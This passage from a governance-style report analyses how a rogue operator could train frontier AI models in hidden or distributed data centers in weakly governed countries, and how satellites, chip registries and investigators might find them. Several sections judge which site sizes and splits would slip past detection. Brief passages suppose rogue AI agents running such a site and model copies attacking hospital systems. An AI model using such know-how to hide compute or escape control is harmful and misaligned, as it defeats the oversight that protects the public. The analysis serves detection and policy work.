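The interruptions take up an average of 10 percent of training time. The efficiency of the training itself is harder to judge. One of Rahman's cases, with seven sites, a smaller model and more frequent exchanges, has an efficiency of 60 percent. The run here has fewer sites and a bigger model, which should raise efficiency, but a longer interval between exchanges, which should lower it, so 60 percent is a reasonable guess. At that efficiency, the run would take about eight months. It would take six months at 80 percent and a year at 40 percent.

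Under the central guess, the five sites, with a combined 25 MW, do as much work as a single site of about 14 MW. They would still finish before a single 10 MW site, which would need about eleven months. But the model would have 14 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B and need 200 times as much compute, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

Training could probably continue if a site were lost, because each of the others has a complete copy of the model. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a different way of splitting training and found that quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived on time. If that applied here, two of the five sites could be offline at once without a sharp drop in quality. But their models were tiny, and the threshold might be quite different for a large one.

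### Power, chips and people

Splitting a site makes it easier to find electricity. A grid that couldn't easily supply 100 MW in one place might supply ten 10 MW loads, and the operator could avoid the largest transformers, which take years to replace. Small sites are also easier to power with flared gas. The average flare could reliably supply a little under 4 MW, so five of them could nearly power the five sites, but no ordinary flare could power a single 25 MW site.

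Splitting the work across several sites doesn't reduce the total energy needed. Five 5 MW sites running on diesel would together need five truckloads a day, the same as one 25 MW site, but each truck would take a different road. Splitting 1 GW into 10 MW sites would require a hundred places, each with power and a tolerant local authority.

Splitting the work also makes the chip problem worse. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce the amount they need. The five sites would need nearly twice as many chips to finish in the 130 days that one 25 MW site would take. An operator that had trouble smuggling enough chips for one site would have to get more of them and deliver them to five countries.

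Going by the earlier staffing estimates, five 5 MW sites would employ about 100 people, including guards, compared with perhaps 50 at a single 25 MW site. Each country would also need its own electrician, spare parts and local protector.

### The chance that someone finds a site

A small site is harder to notice than a large one, but five of them give outsiders five chances. If each site has the same independent chance p of discovery during the run, then:

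chance that outsiders find at least one = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If the work is split across five small sites, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 41 percent. Splitting therefore makes a first discovery less likely only if each small site is less than about a fifth as likely to be found as a single large one.

Splitting the work also makes the run harder to stop after a discovery than if it were all at one large site. Closing one of five sites leaves most of the chips working, and other governments would have to deal with four more host countries to stop the rest. But the sites are linked by their suppliers, payments and network traffic. Rahman argues that inspecting even one site could expose the others, and that authorities should therefore coordinate inspections of all the suspected sites.

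Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal distributed training, because the traffic would be encrypted and ordinary in volume. Limiting connection speeds would hurt the public far more than a determined developer. Cloud companies can recognise training from a customer's power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative tests. Ansari notes that this gets harder when a customer divides the work among several providers.

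Rahman has more confidence in chip registries with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Financial investigations should help too, since even the 10²⁵ case involves hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well against private groups, because scattered sites need more workers, but poorly against states.

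Registration and inspections need a local government that can enforce them. Without one, exporting countries can still track chips and follow payments from abroad, and offer rewards to technicians who leave. Splitting the work across several sites makes these measures more effective, because the operator has to buy more chips, make more payments and trust more people.

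## How visible a data center would be

Inspectors, police and foreign governments can act only against a site they know about. Satellite images would very probably reveal a 100 MW site during construction. A 10 MW site is recognisable if somebody examines the right place, but a 1 MW site looks much like the back of a hotel. At every size, proving what the chips are doing is harder than finding the building.

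### From cleared land to running chips

A large data center leaves different traces at each stage of its construction.

| Stage | What shows from above | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing land | bare earth, new roads, fences | land deals, permits, contractors |
| Foundations and steel frame | the outline of the halls, sometimes the planned rows of racks | hundreds of builders, deliveries of steel and cement |
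| Roof and walls | a large pale roof without a warehouse's loading bays | few |
| Power equipment | a yard of transformers, rows of generators, the round exhaust stacks of gas turbines | equipment orders, a request to the power company |
| Cooling equipment | rows of boxes or towers with fans on top | equipment orders, a water supply |
| Installing chips | almost nothing | export papers, air cargo, payments |
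| Running | turning fans, water vapour, heat, parked cars | power bills or fuel trucks, staff, network traffic |

Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia shows how analysts follow a site from outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing to October 2023. By February 2025 one building was structurally complete. In June the analysts judged it to be running, because coloured smears in a satellite image showed that some of its cooling fans were turning. By March 2026 another building had cooling towers too, but a crane stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers. The analysts counted it as running only in May, when its fans were moving and cars stood outside.

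Outsiders therefore had 20 months to notice the first building before it began operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a similar project, a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the UAE. An image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards but nothing that indicates a data center. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

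The study also looks at xAI's site in Memphis, where the company had permits for only 15 of its 35 gas turbines. An image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines. Analysts estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 MW by comparing its size with that of a known one, and the local power company's announcement supported the estimate.

Both sites were public knowledge, so the study is good evidence that outsiders can track a known project. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers.

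Some projects also skip the early stages of construction, as xAI did in Memphis by putting its first chips in an empty factory. A 1 MW site in prefabricated containers would need hardly any groundwork.

### What a satellite image can show

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table shows how many pixels the buildings at three of the reference sites would fill. The assumed buildings are two containers for 1 MW, a 2,000-square-metre building for 10 MW, and a 100,000-square-metre building, the size of Ajman, for 100 MW.

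| Type of image | Pixel width | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | less than 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| HotSat-2, infrared | 3.5 m | 5 | 160 | 8,000 |
| Commercial optical | 50 cm | 230 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Best commercial optical | 30 cm | 640 | 22,000 | 1.1 million |

Free satellite images can show that something large is under construction. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 data and found a detectable break from construction at 19 sites. Only 14 showed a substantial loss of vegetation, so vegetation loss would probably be a weaker sign in a desert. Analysts need sharper images to recognise the building as a data center. Substations and cooling towers are visible at 50 cm resolution, but seeing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires about 30 cm.

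The power supply can be easier to see than the building. A 10 MW site running on solar power would need about half a square kilometre of panels, 250 times the area of the building.

Revisit time, the gap between a satellite's passes over the same place, matters while a site is changing. Sentinel-2 satellites pass about every five days. If clouds hide the ground on 70 percent of passes, analysts get a clear view every 17 days on average, with much longer gaps in a rainy season. That is still frequent enough to spot a hall that takes a year to build. Commercial satellites take sharp images mainly where customers ask for them, so a remote province may have none from the month analysts need.

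Searching a whole country is possible but expensive. Kenya covers about 580,000 square kilometres. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists gives, one set of sharp images would cost $8.7 million. An analyst who spent a minute on each square kilometre would need about five years. A great power could easily afford this, especially if software screened the images first, but few research groups could.

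A 10 MW data center in a 2,000-square-metre building gives off about 5,000 watts of heat per square metre, five times the strength of the midday sun. But most of that heat leaves as warm air or vapour, and infrared satellites measure the temperature of surfaces. The blogger Masley, criticising a paper about heat around data centers, argues that data centers look hot from space simply because they are buildings.

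Infrared is more useful for checking whether a known building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland Data Center that had all its cooling equipment and a reported start date of October 2025. A review of its heat months later found that it wasn't operating. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu likewise promises to show customers when a data center goes live. Both companies sell this service, and neither account shows how often the method is wrong.

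### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or an existing database, then looks for the site in satellite images. It checks what it finds against building and pollution permits. To estimate the power of the computers inside, it counts the cooling units and measures their fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

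The overhead allows for heat from lights and power equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

The method is usually less precise than that. Based on manufacturers' specifications, true capacity could be as low as half the estimate or as high as twice it, because the same equipment can run in different ways. Actual errors have been smaller. When Epoch AI compared its model's estimates with other available figures, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures, although it had used some of them to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a 10 MW site means an estimate between about 7 and 14 MW.

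Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. The analysts once estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because they took its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Converting power into compute adds uncertainty. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Abilene about 1,240, because their chips differ. An analyst who knew only the power of a site in Libya might misjudge its compute by a factor of 2.6. For well-documented sites, analysts can narrow the range by looking up which chips the owner has been buying.

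### How much compute searchers have found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites in November of that year. They held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, an estimated 15 percent or so of the world's total. The hub's share had risen to 26 percent by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. It reached 44 percent across 86 sites by September and 46 percent by 3 December, though Epoch AI's range for the latest figure is 30 to 79 percent.

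A small research organisation, working mainly from public sources, tripled its coverage in a year while the world's stock of chips was growing fast. This shows that many large sites are easy to find once people look for them. But the project concentrates on sites planned to reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The smallest sites it covers are just under 50 MW, so its success is weak evidence that a 10 MW site would be found.

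The best test of smaller sites used a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program correctly identified every sampled site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW a site becomes recognisable, and a better program might find smaller sites.

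Recognising a data center in a chosen image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings large enough for a 10 MW site, and a program wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Analysts would have to check 200 false alarms to find one real site. They could do that with sharper images, but it would take time and money.

### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask at what size each method of finding hidden chips would fail. They write about enforcing an international agreement on AI, but the same physical signs would matter for a rogue operator. They assume about 1 MW per 1,000 H100e, so three of their four sizes nearly match the reference sites.

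| H100e | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like it | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large plant | few buildings | detectable | difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | some large commercial buildings | mostly detectable | may escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | hard to distinguish | harder still |
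| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | shops and offices everywhere | no distinctive sign | no distinctive sign |

A 10 MW data center is unusual because it has a lot of cooling for a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 2,000-square-metre building with a row of towers is therefore suspicious.

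The argument for 10 MW depends on analysts seeing the cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At two-thirds of an H100 each, 20,000 of these chips come to about 13,000 H100e. Analysts can still recognise the buildings because Amazon has used the same design elsewhere. They found some in Mississippi by reading which county Amazon was building in, then searching it for cleared land and familiar roofs. They would have no such clues for an unknown company's first building.

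Electricity records could also help identify data centers, which use power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use far less at night. But smelters, cold stores and bitcoin mines also have steady demand, and an operator with its own generators doesn't appear in the power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the size of the load doesn't distinguish a 1 MW data center from a large hospital.

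Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace. A militia would be less able than a strong state to keep them out, and the recognised government might permit the flights. Sensors placed near a building can pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, even if it is underground. This can help confirm a suspected site, but it isn't a way to search a whole country. Network monitoring provides weak evidence, because the heaviest traffic in training stays inside the site.

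### A million chips without a known owner

Sales records give a rough limit on how much compute could be hidden altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million H100e, the estimated total sold by early 2026. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of this remainder, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for.

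A million H100e could fill a 1 GW site, so the sales records alone don't rule out a hidden site of any reference size. They also don't show which building a chip went into, even if they identify the company that bought it. The limit may also have risen since. If the same share of about 50 million H100e were missing at the end of 2026, the total would be 2.5 million.

There is no sign that anyone has gathered those chips in one place, and a site that large would be very hard to hide. The figure is mainly useful as a warning that 9,000 missing chips, enough for a 10 MW site, would hardly affect the accounts.

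Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e boundary rests on one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimates for deliberately hidden sites are even less certain, because hardly anyone has tested detection against an owner trying to avoid it. They also use Epoch AI's older coverage figure of 15 percent, although coverage had reached 26 percent four months before their paper appeared. The newer figure makes hidden 100 MW sites less likely but hardly changes the likelihood of hidden 10 MW sites, because Epoch AI's project still concentrates on much larger ones.

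### Could a weak state hide as much as China?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could hide from the supervision that *AI 2040* proposes. It gives an 80 percent chance that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before an agreement with the United States, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the share is so small because most chips are in data centers too big to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the others through the manufacturers' customer records.

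If the world has about 50 million H100e, that range comes to 50,000 to 700,000 H100e. With Blackwell-class chips, the hidden sites would need 56 to 780 MW of power.

A weakly governed state would struggle to reach even the low end. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so 0.1 percent of the world total is only one in every hundred of its chips. It also makes chips that don't appear in any American company's records, and it has hundreds of ordinary data centers where extra hardware would not stand out. For an African state, hiding 50,000 H100e would mean hiding probably more than half of what the whole continent had at the end of 2025. The state would have to import nearly all of them, which would leave sales records.

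But a rogue operator might not need so many. A 10 MW site with Blackwell chips would hold only 0.018 percent of the world's compute, less than a fifth of the low end of the Chinese range. The estimate also assumes that the US carries out the plan's chip-tracking policies competently, and most of those policies don't exist yet. For now, diverting enough chips for one 10 MW site is probably easier than the estimate suggests, even for people without a state's help.

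Smaller diversions still leave records. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly the price of the chips for a 1 MW site. So an investigator with trade data can find quite small shipments, though C4ADS was looking at a trade that many people already suspected.

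### Sparse surroundings and thin records

A data center might stand out more in a poor country than in a rich one. Virginia has hundreds of large buildings with rooftop cooling units, but a remote province may have none, so a new building with its own substation would be an obvious thing to investigate. Weather satellites also record lights at night, and a new bright spot in a dark region would show that someone there had a good supply of electricity. If a data center ran on gas that was previously burned off in a large flare, the satellites that count flares would show the flame shrinking or going out.

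Its power demand would also be conspicuous, since a single 10 MW site would have added a third to what all of East Africa's data centers drew in 2025. Engineers at the local power company would certainly know about a customer that large, as would the drivers delivering fuel if the site had its own generators.

However, people who notice a data center may have nobody to tell, or the operator may be paying them. Analysts abroad depend on documents that weakly governed states often lack, such as pollution permits, local newspapers and public land registers. Epoch AI's August 2026 directory covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia and named no other continent. This partly reflects where the big data centers are, but it also means few people have had practice studying sites in Africa or South America.

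Without public records, even huge data centers can be hard to identify, as in China. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database were Chinese, because open sources are limited. Epoch AI published its study of Horinger 17 months after the first building there began running, though it may have known about the site earlier. In 17 months, a 100 MW site with Blackwell chips could complete more than a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

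Governments have far better satellites than research groups, but they also need them for other purposes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. This suggests such monitoring is still incomplete, though outsiders can't know what the agencies already do.

A data center is easier to spot in empty surroundings, but in Ethiopia or on the Myanmar border it would be one of many unusual buildings. Many of Ethiopia's bitcoin mines have the same transformers and rows of fans as an AI site, and the Myanmar border has hundreds of illegal buildings.

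Sparse surroundings would make a 100 MW site even easier to see, and construction would take a year or more, giving outsiders time to notice it. Poor records might delay detection by some months. A 10 MW site would probably benefit more from the fact that nobody is looking for it. It could operate for a long time without attracting foreign attention, but after one tip from a driver or an electrician, analysts would know where to look and could order an image within days. Even then, a 1 MW site would be hard to pick out unless the tip included an address.

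### Finding a building and proving its use

An image of a data center doesn't show the chips inside. At Horinger, analysts distinguished two zones with enough cooling for AI from a third without it. Enough cooling is useful evidence of AI but not proof, because Bitcoin mining rigs also turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 10 MW mine may need as much cooling as a 10 MW AI site. Liquid cooling makes it more likely that a site runs AI, but some miners use it too.

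Even when outsiders know that a site is an AI data center, they may not know who is using it. Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company rents a data center in the United States, where both landlord and tenant are known businesses. The building would look the same from outside whether it held a university's research cluster or a population of rogue agents. Swings in power use during training would be a clue, but measuring them requires a meter on the supply line or the power company's help.

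Better evidence usually has to come from people or documents. A technician might bring out photographs, a broker might admit where the servers went, or an inspector might get inside. In a weakly governed state, an inspector would need consent from whoever controls the area, and that person often has a share in the data center's income.

In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, because officials believed it was involved in making nerve gas. They knew exactly where the factory was, but their evidence about what it made was mainly a soil sample, which many experts have since disputed. A government that remembers such a mistake may wait for more proof before it acts against a data center, which would give the operator more time.

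Sometimes investigators can discover what a data center is being used for before they find the building. If copies of a model break into hospital computer systems, the hospitals will notice, and investigators can study the attacks and try to trace the traffic. This works as well for a 1 MW site as for a 1 GW one, because it depends on what the copies do. But attackers commonly work through other people's computers, so investigators may know what an AI system is doing for months before they find out which country it is in.

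## Candidate countries compared

Paraguay, Laos and Ethiopia could each probably power a 100 MW site by the end of 2028, but only with the help of a government that could also shut it down. In the militia areas of Myanmar, hardly anyone could enforce a closure order, but an operator would struggle to get more than 10 MW. Iraq and Nigeria fall in between because both have plenty of gas but few places that turn it into steady electricity.

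### Eight countries side by side

The table covers these six countries and two better-governed ones, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which already attract large AI projects. The governance column gives each country's 2024 score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where 0 means very corrupt and 100 very clean. Like other national indices, the score is a poor guide to who controls a country's territory. Paraguay scores lower than Ethiopia, yet its government controls nearly all of its territory, while the Ethiopian government has been fighting insurgents in the country's two most populous regions.

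Ethiopia's electricity total is calculated from Addis Fortune's figures. Bitcoin miners used 27 percent of national production in 2024/25, which equalled 43.1 percent of the 15,760 GWh that the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam should produce each year. Paraguay's figures, from The Asunción Times' *International Day Of Clean Energy* and *Itaipu Makes History*, are for consumption rather than production because the country's shared dams also supply Brazil and Argentina.

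The chip column applies the American rule of November 2026. Ethiopia's position is unclear because the United States began refusing arms exports to Ethiopian security forces in 2021, and an exporter would have to check whether that policy still counts as an embargo.

| Country | Corruption score (2024) | Electricity per year; peak demand | Reliability | Spare or stranded energy | Submarine cables | US chip licence needed? | Largest known data center |
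|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 37 | 25 TWh (2024/25); average 2.9 GW | miners got 23% of contracted power (2026) | about 1 GW of hydropower in wet years | none (landlocked) | unclear | bitcoin mines of 80 MW or more |
| Paraguay | 24 | 29 TWh used; peak 5.3 GW (2025) | local cuts in hot weather | 1.2 GW from Itaipú (2025) | none (landlocked) | no | HIVE's bitcoin mines, 300 MW in total (2025) |
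| Laos | 33 | about 50 TWh, mostly for export (2023) | shortages in the dry season | 350 MW that miners gave up (2025) | none (landlocked) | yes | bitcoin mines, 150 MW in total (2025) |
| Iraq | 26 | about 150 TWh (2023); peak about 55 GW (2025) | daily rationing in summer | flared gas for 3.9 GW (2024) | at least 2 | yes | telecom sites of a few MW |
| Nigeria | 26 | about 40 TWh on the grid (2024); record supply 5.8 GW (2025) | about 12 grid collapses (2024) | flared gas for 1.4 GW (2025) | 7 (2024) | no | Rack Centre, Lagos, 13.5 MW (2025) |
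| Myanmar | 16 | about 20 TWh; peak over 4 GW (2023) | long daily cuts | gas and hydropower for export | at least 2 | yes | sites of a few MW in Yangon |
| UAE | 68 | about 165 TWh (2023); average 19 GW | about a minute of cuts a year in Dubai (2024) | several GW idle in winter | more than 10 | yes | OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site, first 200 MW under construction (2025) |
| Malaysia | 50 | about 190 TWh (2023); peak 20 GW on the peninsula (2024) | under an hour of cuts a year | several GW of reserve capacity | more than 20 | yes, unless the buyer has a US headquarters | Nusajaya, 473 MW of IT power (2026) |

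### The largest site each country could power

The site sizes below are inferences from these figures and from what builders have managed before, not published forecasts. They assume that the operator can pay and that whoever controls the power supply agrees to the project.

Ethiopia could probably power a 100 MW site. Private firms have built bitcoin mines nearly that large there, although some of the biggest figures combine several sites. Phoenix Group's 132 MW consists of 30 MW at an industrial park in Addis Ababa, 20 MW elsewhere and 82 MW under development at two other locations, according to 2merkato's *Ethiopia*. Drought is the limiting factor. The state utility, EEP, is trying to protect its domestic customers and its export contracts with neighboring countries, Capital Newspaper reports, so miners get power last. Exports also earn scarce foreign currency, bringing in $76.62 million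 in the first quarter of the current fiscal year, according to Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026), though that may include payments from miners. A 100 MW AI site would need the federal government to give it priority over at least some of these customers.

Paraguay could easily power a 100 MW site, but 1 GW looks harder than it did a year ago. The Itaipú dam generated just over 72 TWh in 2025, according to the website xgwise, and half of that belongs to Paraguay. The country used 25.8 TWh of its share, which left about 10 TWh, or 1,170 MW on average, down from around 1,500 MW in 2024. National demand grew by 12.5 percent in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will use up this surplus in less than three years, even without a large AI site.

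Paraguay's hydropower is limited by the amount of water available over a whole year rather than by the number of turbines. When national demand reached a record 5,280 MW, the Itaipú dam supplied 3,745 MW, little more than half of what Paraguay's turbines there can produce. An operator would need the state utility, ANDE, to connect it. To get the special AI tariff, it would also need approval from a joint commission that includes two ministries (*Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates*, MercoPress, 2026).

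Laos has power that bitcoin miners no longer use. The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026* (2025) reports that their demand had fallen from a peak of 500 MW to about 150 MW, and that the government wanted to prioritize AI data centers, metal refining and electric vehicles. A 100 MW site would use less than a third of the about 350 MW the miners had stopped using.

The limiting factor in Laos is electricity supply in the dry season, when the country often has to buy power back from Thailand at a higher price, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. Yet The Laotian Times' *Lao Electricity Exports to Vietnam Surge as Regional Energy Trade Expands* (2026) reports that Vietnam imported 2.92 billion kWh from Laos, an average of 1,350 MW, during the dry season months of January to March 2026. Many Lao power stations sell their output abroad under long contracts, so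 that power isn't readily available to a new domestic customer. A data center operator would need the state utility's help and probably China's consent, because a majority Chinese-owned company runs the high-voltage network.

A large site could also be unpopular in Laos, where officials blame miners for worsening blackouts, the Pulitzer Center reports. It also states that mining used more than a third of the country's electricity output in one year, but that can only be true of the electricity supplied to domestic customers, because even 500 MW running all year would use 4.4 TWh, less than a tenth of what Laos generates.

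Iraq flares enough gas to power dozens of 100 MW sites, but in the summer of 2025 its power stations met only about half of peak demand. The safer estimate is that it could host a 10 MW site with its own generators at an oil field. A 100 MW site might be possible at one of the giant southern fields, or in the Kurdistan Region, which has its own gas supply. The binding constraint is clean, steady gas, which an oil company would have to provide. The operator would also need whichever force guards the field to leave the site alone, and would have to get its chips past American export controls.

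Nigeria has better cables than the other five and, like Paraguay, can import advanced chips without a licence. Its main limit is power. The grid's record output is 5.8 GW for more than 200 million people, and data centers in Lagos rely heavily on their own gas and diesel generators. A 10 MW site could do the same without much help from the state. A 100 MW site would need a partner with a large gas supply, such as a refinery or an industrial group, and would be hard to build in two years.

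Myanmar could probably support 10 MW at most in the places where a rogue operator would be safest. A 1 MW site could run on diesel, as many scam compounds there have. A 10 MW site would need two fuel trucks a day or a power line from Thailand or China, so the operator would need a militia to protect the site and a neighboring country to tolerate it. The national grid has larger power stations, but it already leaves many homes without electricity for much of the day, and using it would mean relying on the junta.

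The UAE and Malaysia could each plausibly host a 1 GW site by the end of 2028. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia already needs roughly 600 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI lists a second DayOne site at Kempas. Both countries depend on American permission for chips, and either government could close a site within hours.

### AI projects announced and built

The most advanced AI project in the six weakly governed countries is in Paraguay. In October 2026 Crusoe, the American company that built the Abilene data center, announced that it would build its first Latin American site in Paraguay with a local developer, Araico. Crusoe plans to have the first computers running by mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026).

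The project could outgrow the 100 MW reference site. Baxtel's *Data Center News* describes a path to 106 MW of IT power, which would need about 140 MW of facility power. InfoNegocios' *Crusoe y Araico preparan un megaproyecto de IA* (2026) mentions a possible expansion to about 280 MW. The Rio Times' *Paraguay AI Hub Gets 286 MW Power Contract* (2026) reports that ANDE has agreed to supply up to 286 MW for 15 years at $48.91 per MWh. This price is more than three times what Brazil pays for Paraguay's surplus, so the government has a good reason to prefer the data center. Using the full 286 MW year-round would cost about $123 million a year.

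The electricity price will rise each year by 2.5 percent or by US inflation, according to *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (Ríos, 2026). These increases are more predictable than the sudden ones that bitcoin miners faced.

The funding is less certain than the power supply. In September, Araico said it planned to invest $12 billion over three years (Chamorro, 2026, *US$ 12.000 millones*). At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, 286 MW would cost about $8.3 billion, which the planned investment would cover. But Crusoe and Araico did not disclose how much they would spend together.

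The US government openly supports the project. The State Department announced the partnership, while ANDE, Paraguay's state utility, had released nothing about the contract and its president did not answer a newspaper's questions, according to Bogarín (2026), in *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA*. A utility that can keep quiet about a contract of this size might also keep quiet about a less respectable customer. But Paraguay's government wants American investment, so an operator defying the United States could not expect the same treatment.

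Paraguay's other AI projects are smaller or less certain. Taiwan is providing $200 million for a data center that should open with 10 MW by the end of 2027, according to Nearshore Americas' *Taiwan Backs Paraguay’s AI Data Center Push*. The final phase would reach 1,000 MW, as Diálogo Américas' *Trusted Technology* reports, but the money committed so far would pay for less than 1 percent of that capacity.

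X8 Cloud, a Los Angeles start-up, has proposed spending up to $50 billion over 30 years. According to Baxtel's *X8 Cloud*, the plan depends on American export approval and long-term financing. The November 2026 rule seems to have removed the export obstacle. In May 2026, months after X8 Cloud and ANDE had signed an agreement, ObrasParaguay's *X8 Cloud Data Center Paraguay* still listed the site and permits as unconfirmed.

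HIVE, a Canadian bitcoin company, already offers an AI cloud service from a data center in Asunción, Paraguay (New Energy Events' *Hive launches AI Cloud platform in Paraguay, advancing HPC and LLM capabilities*). Its bitcoin business is far larger. Water Power Magazine reports that HIVE planned to add 100 MW in 2026, which would bring its Paraguayan total to 400 MW. No other company in the six countries is known to have as much electricity for computing.

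Ethiopia's government wants to own part of the computing industry. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed announced in January 2026 that a state investment fund would jointly operate computing businesses, according to Seetao's *Ethiopia deploys computing power industry with national strength* (2026). A state partner could protect a site from power cuts, but its officials would also know what equipment was there. Laos has set aside power for AI data centers, but no large one is publicly known to operate there.

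Nigeria's new data centers mostly serve ordinary business customers. The telecom company MTN opened the first 4.5 MW of a planned 20 MW site in Lagos in July 2025, and its rival Airtel has been building a 38 MW site. Public reporting shows no comparable AI project under construction in Iraq or Myanmar.

Nusajaya, in Malaysia, has more operating capacity than all the AI sites companies have definite plans for in the six weakly governed countries combined. In the UAE, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW project in 2025 and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026, but the Iranian attacks then led the government to revise its plans.

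### Why power and government tend to go together

Among the eight countries, those that score better on corruption can generally power larger sites. Myanmar ranks lowest on both measures, while Malaysia and the UAE rank highest. Paraguay is the exception, with the second-worst corruption score and one of the largest power surpluses. Eight countries are too few to prove a relationship, especially since the site sizes are estimates and the selection favours places with unusual amounts of energy.

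There is still good reason to expect the pattern, because a government that can build and run a large dam usually has some control over the area around it. Such a dam takes years of construction, billions of dollars and a network of power lines that someone has to guard and repair. Ethiopia raised 91 percent of the $5 billion for the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam at home, through state funds, bonds and citizens' contributions, according to Power Line's *Ethiopia inaugurates 5,150 MW GERD and aims for regional power export leadership* (2025). This suggests that the Ethiopian state is not weak in every way, even if it can't keep order in all its provinces.

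A stronger partner often supplies the money or skill that a government lacks. Brazil co-owns the Itaipú dam with Paraguay, and foreign lenders financed much of Laos's hydropower. Such partners make large sites possible but also give another state a way to stop them. An operator in Laos might avoid American pressure but depend on Chinese engineers, and on Chinese hardware too if it couldn't buy Nvidia's chips.

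Gas weakens the connection, because an oil company can generate power on its own site even when the national grid fails. Nigeria's Dangote refinery, near Lagos, has a power station of about 435 MW, equal to more than 7 percent of the grid's record output. The refinery needs much of that power itself, but a company that can build one such station could build another. The refinery's owner would be unlikely to host a rogue operator, because it has a multi-billion-dollar business to lose.

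The Kurdistan Region of Iraq is another partial exception. It has its own government and security forces, and gas from one field, Khor Mor, generates most of its electricity. In November 2025 an attack on the field stopped production and cut off power to much of the region for several days. A data center there would have a better power supply than in most of Iraq, but an attacker could shut it down by attacking the gas field.

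Wa State, an area of Myanmar on the Chinese border, comes closer to what a rogue operator would want. The United Wa State Army runs it almost as a separate country, and Myanmar's junta has little say there. But much of its electricity, phone service and internet comes from China. In 2024 China reportedly cut power and internet to the nearby territory of another armed group, the MNDAA, to make it halt an offensive. The MNDAA handed the city of Lashio back to the junta in April 2025.

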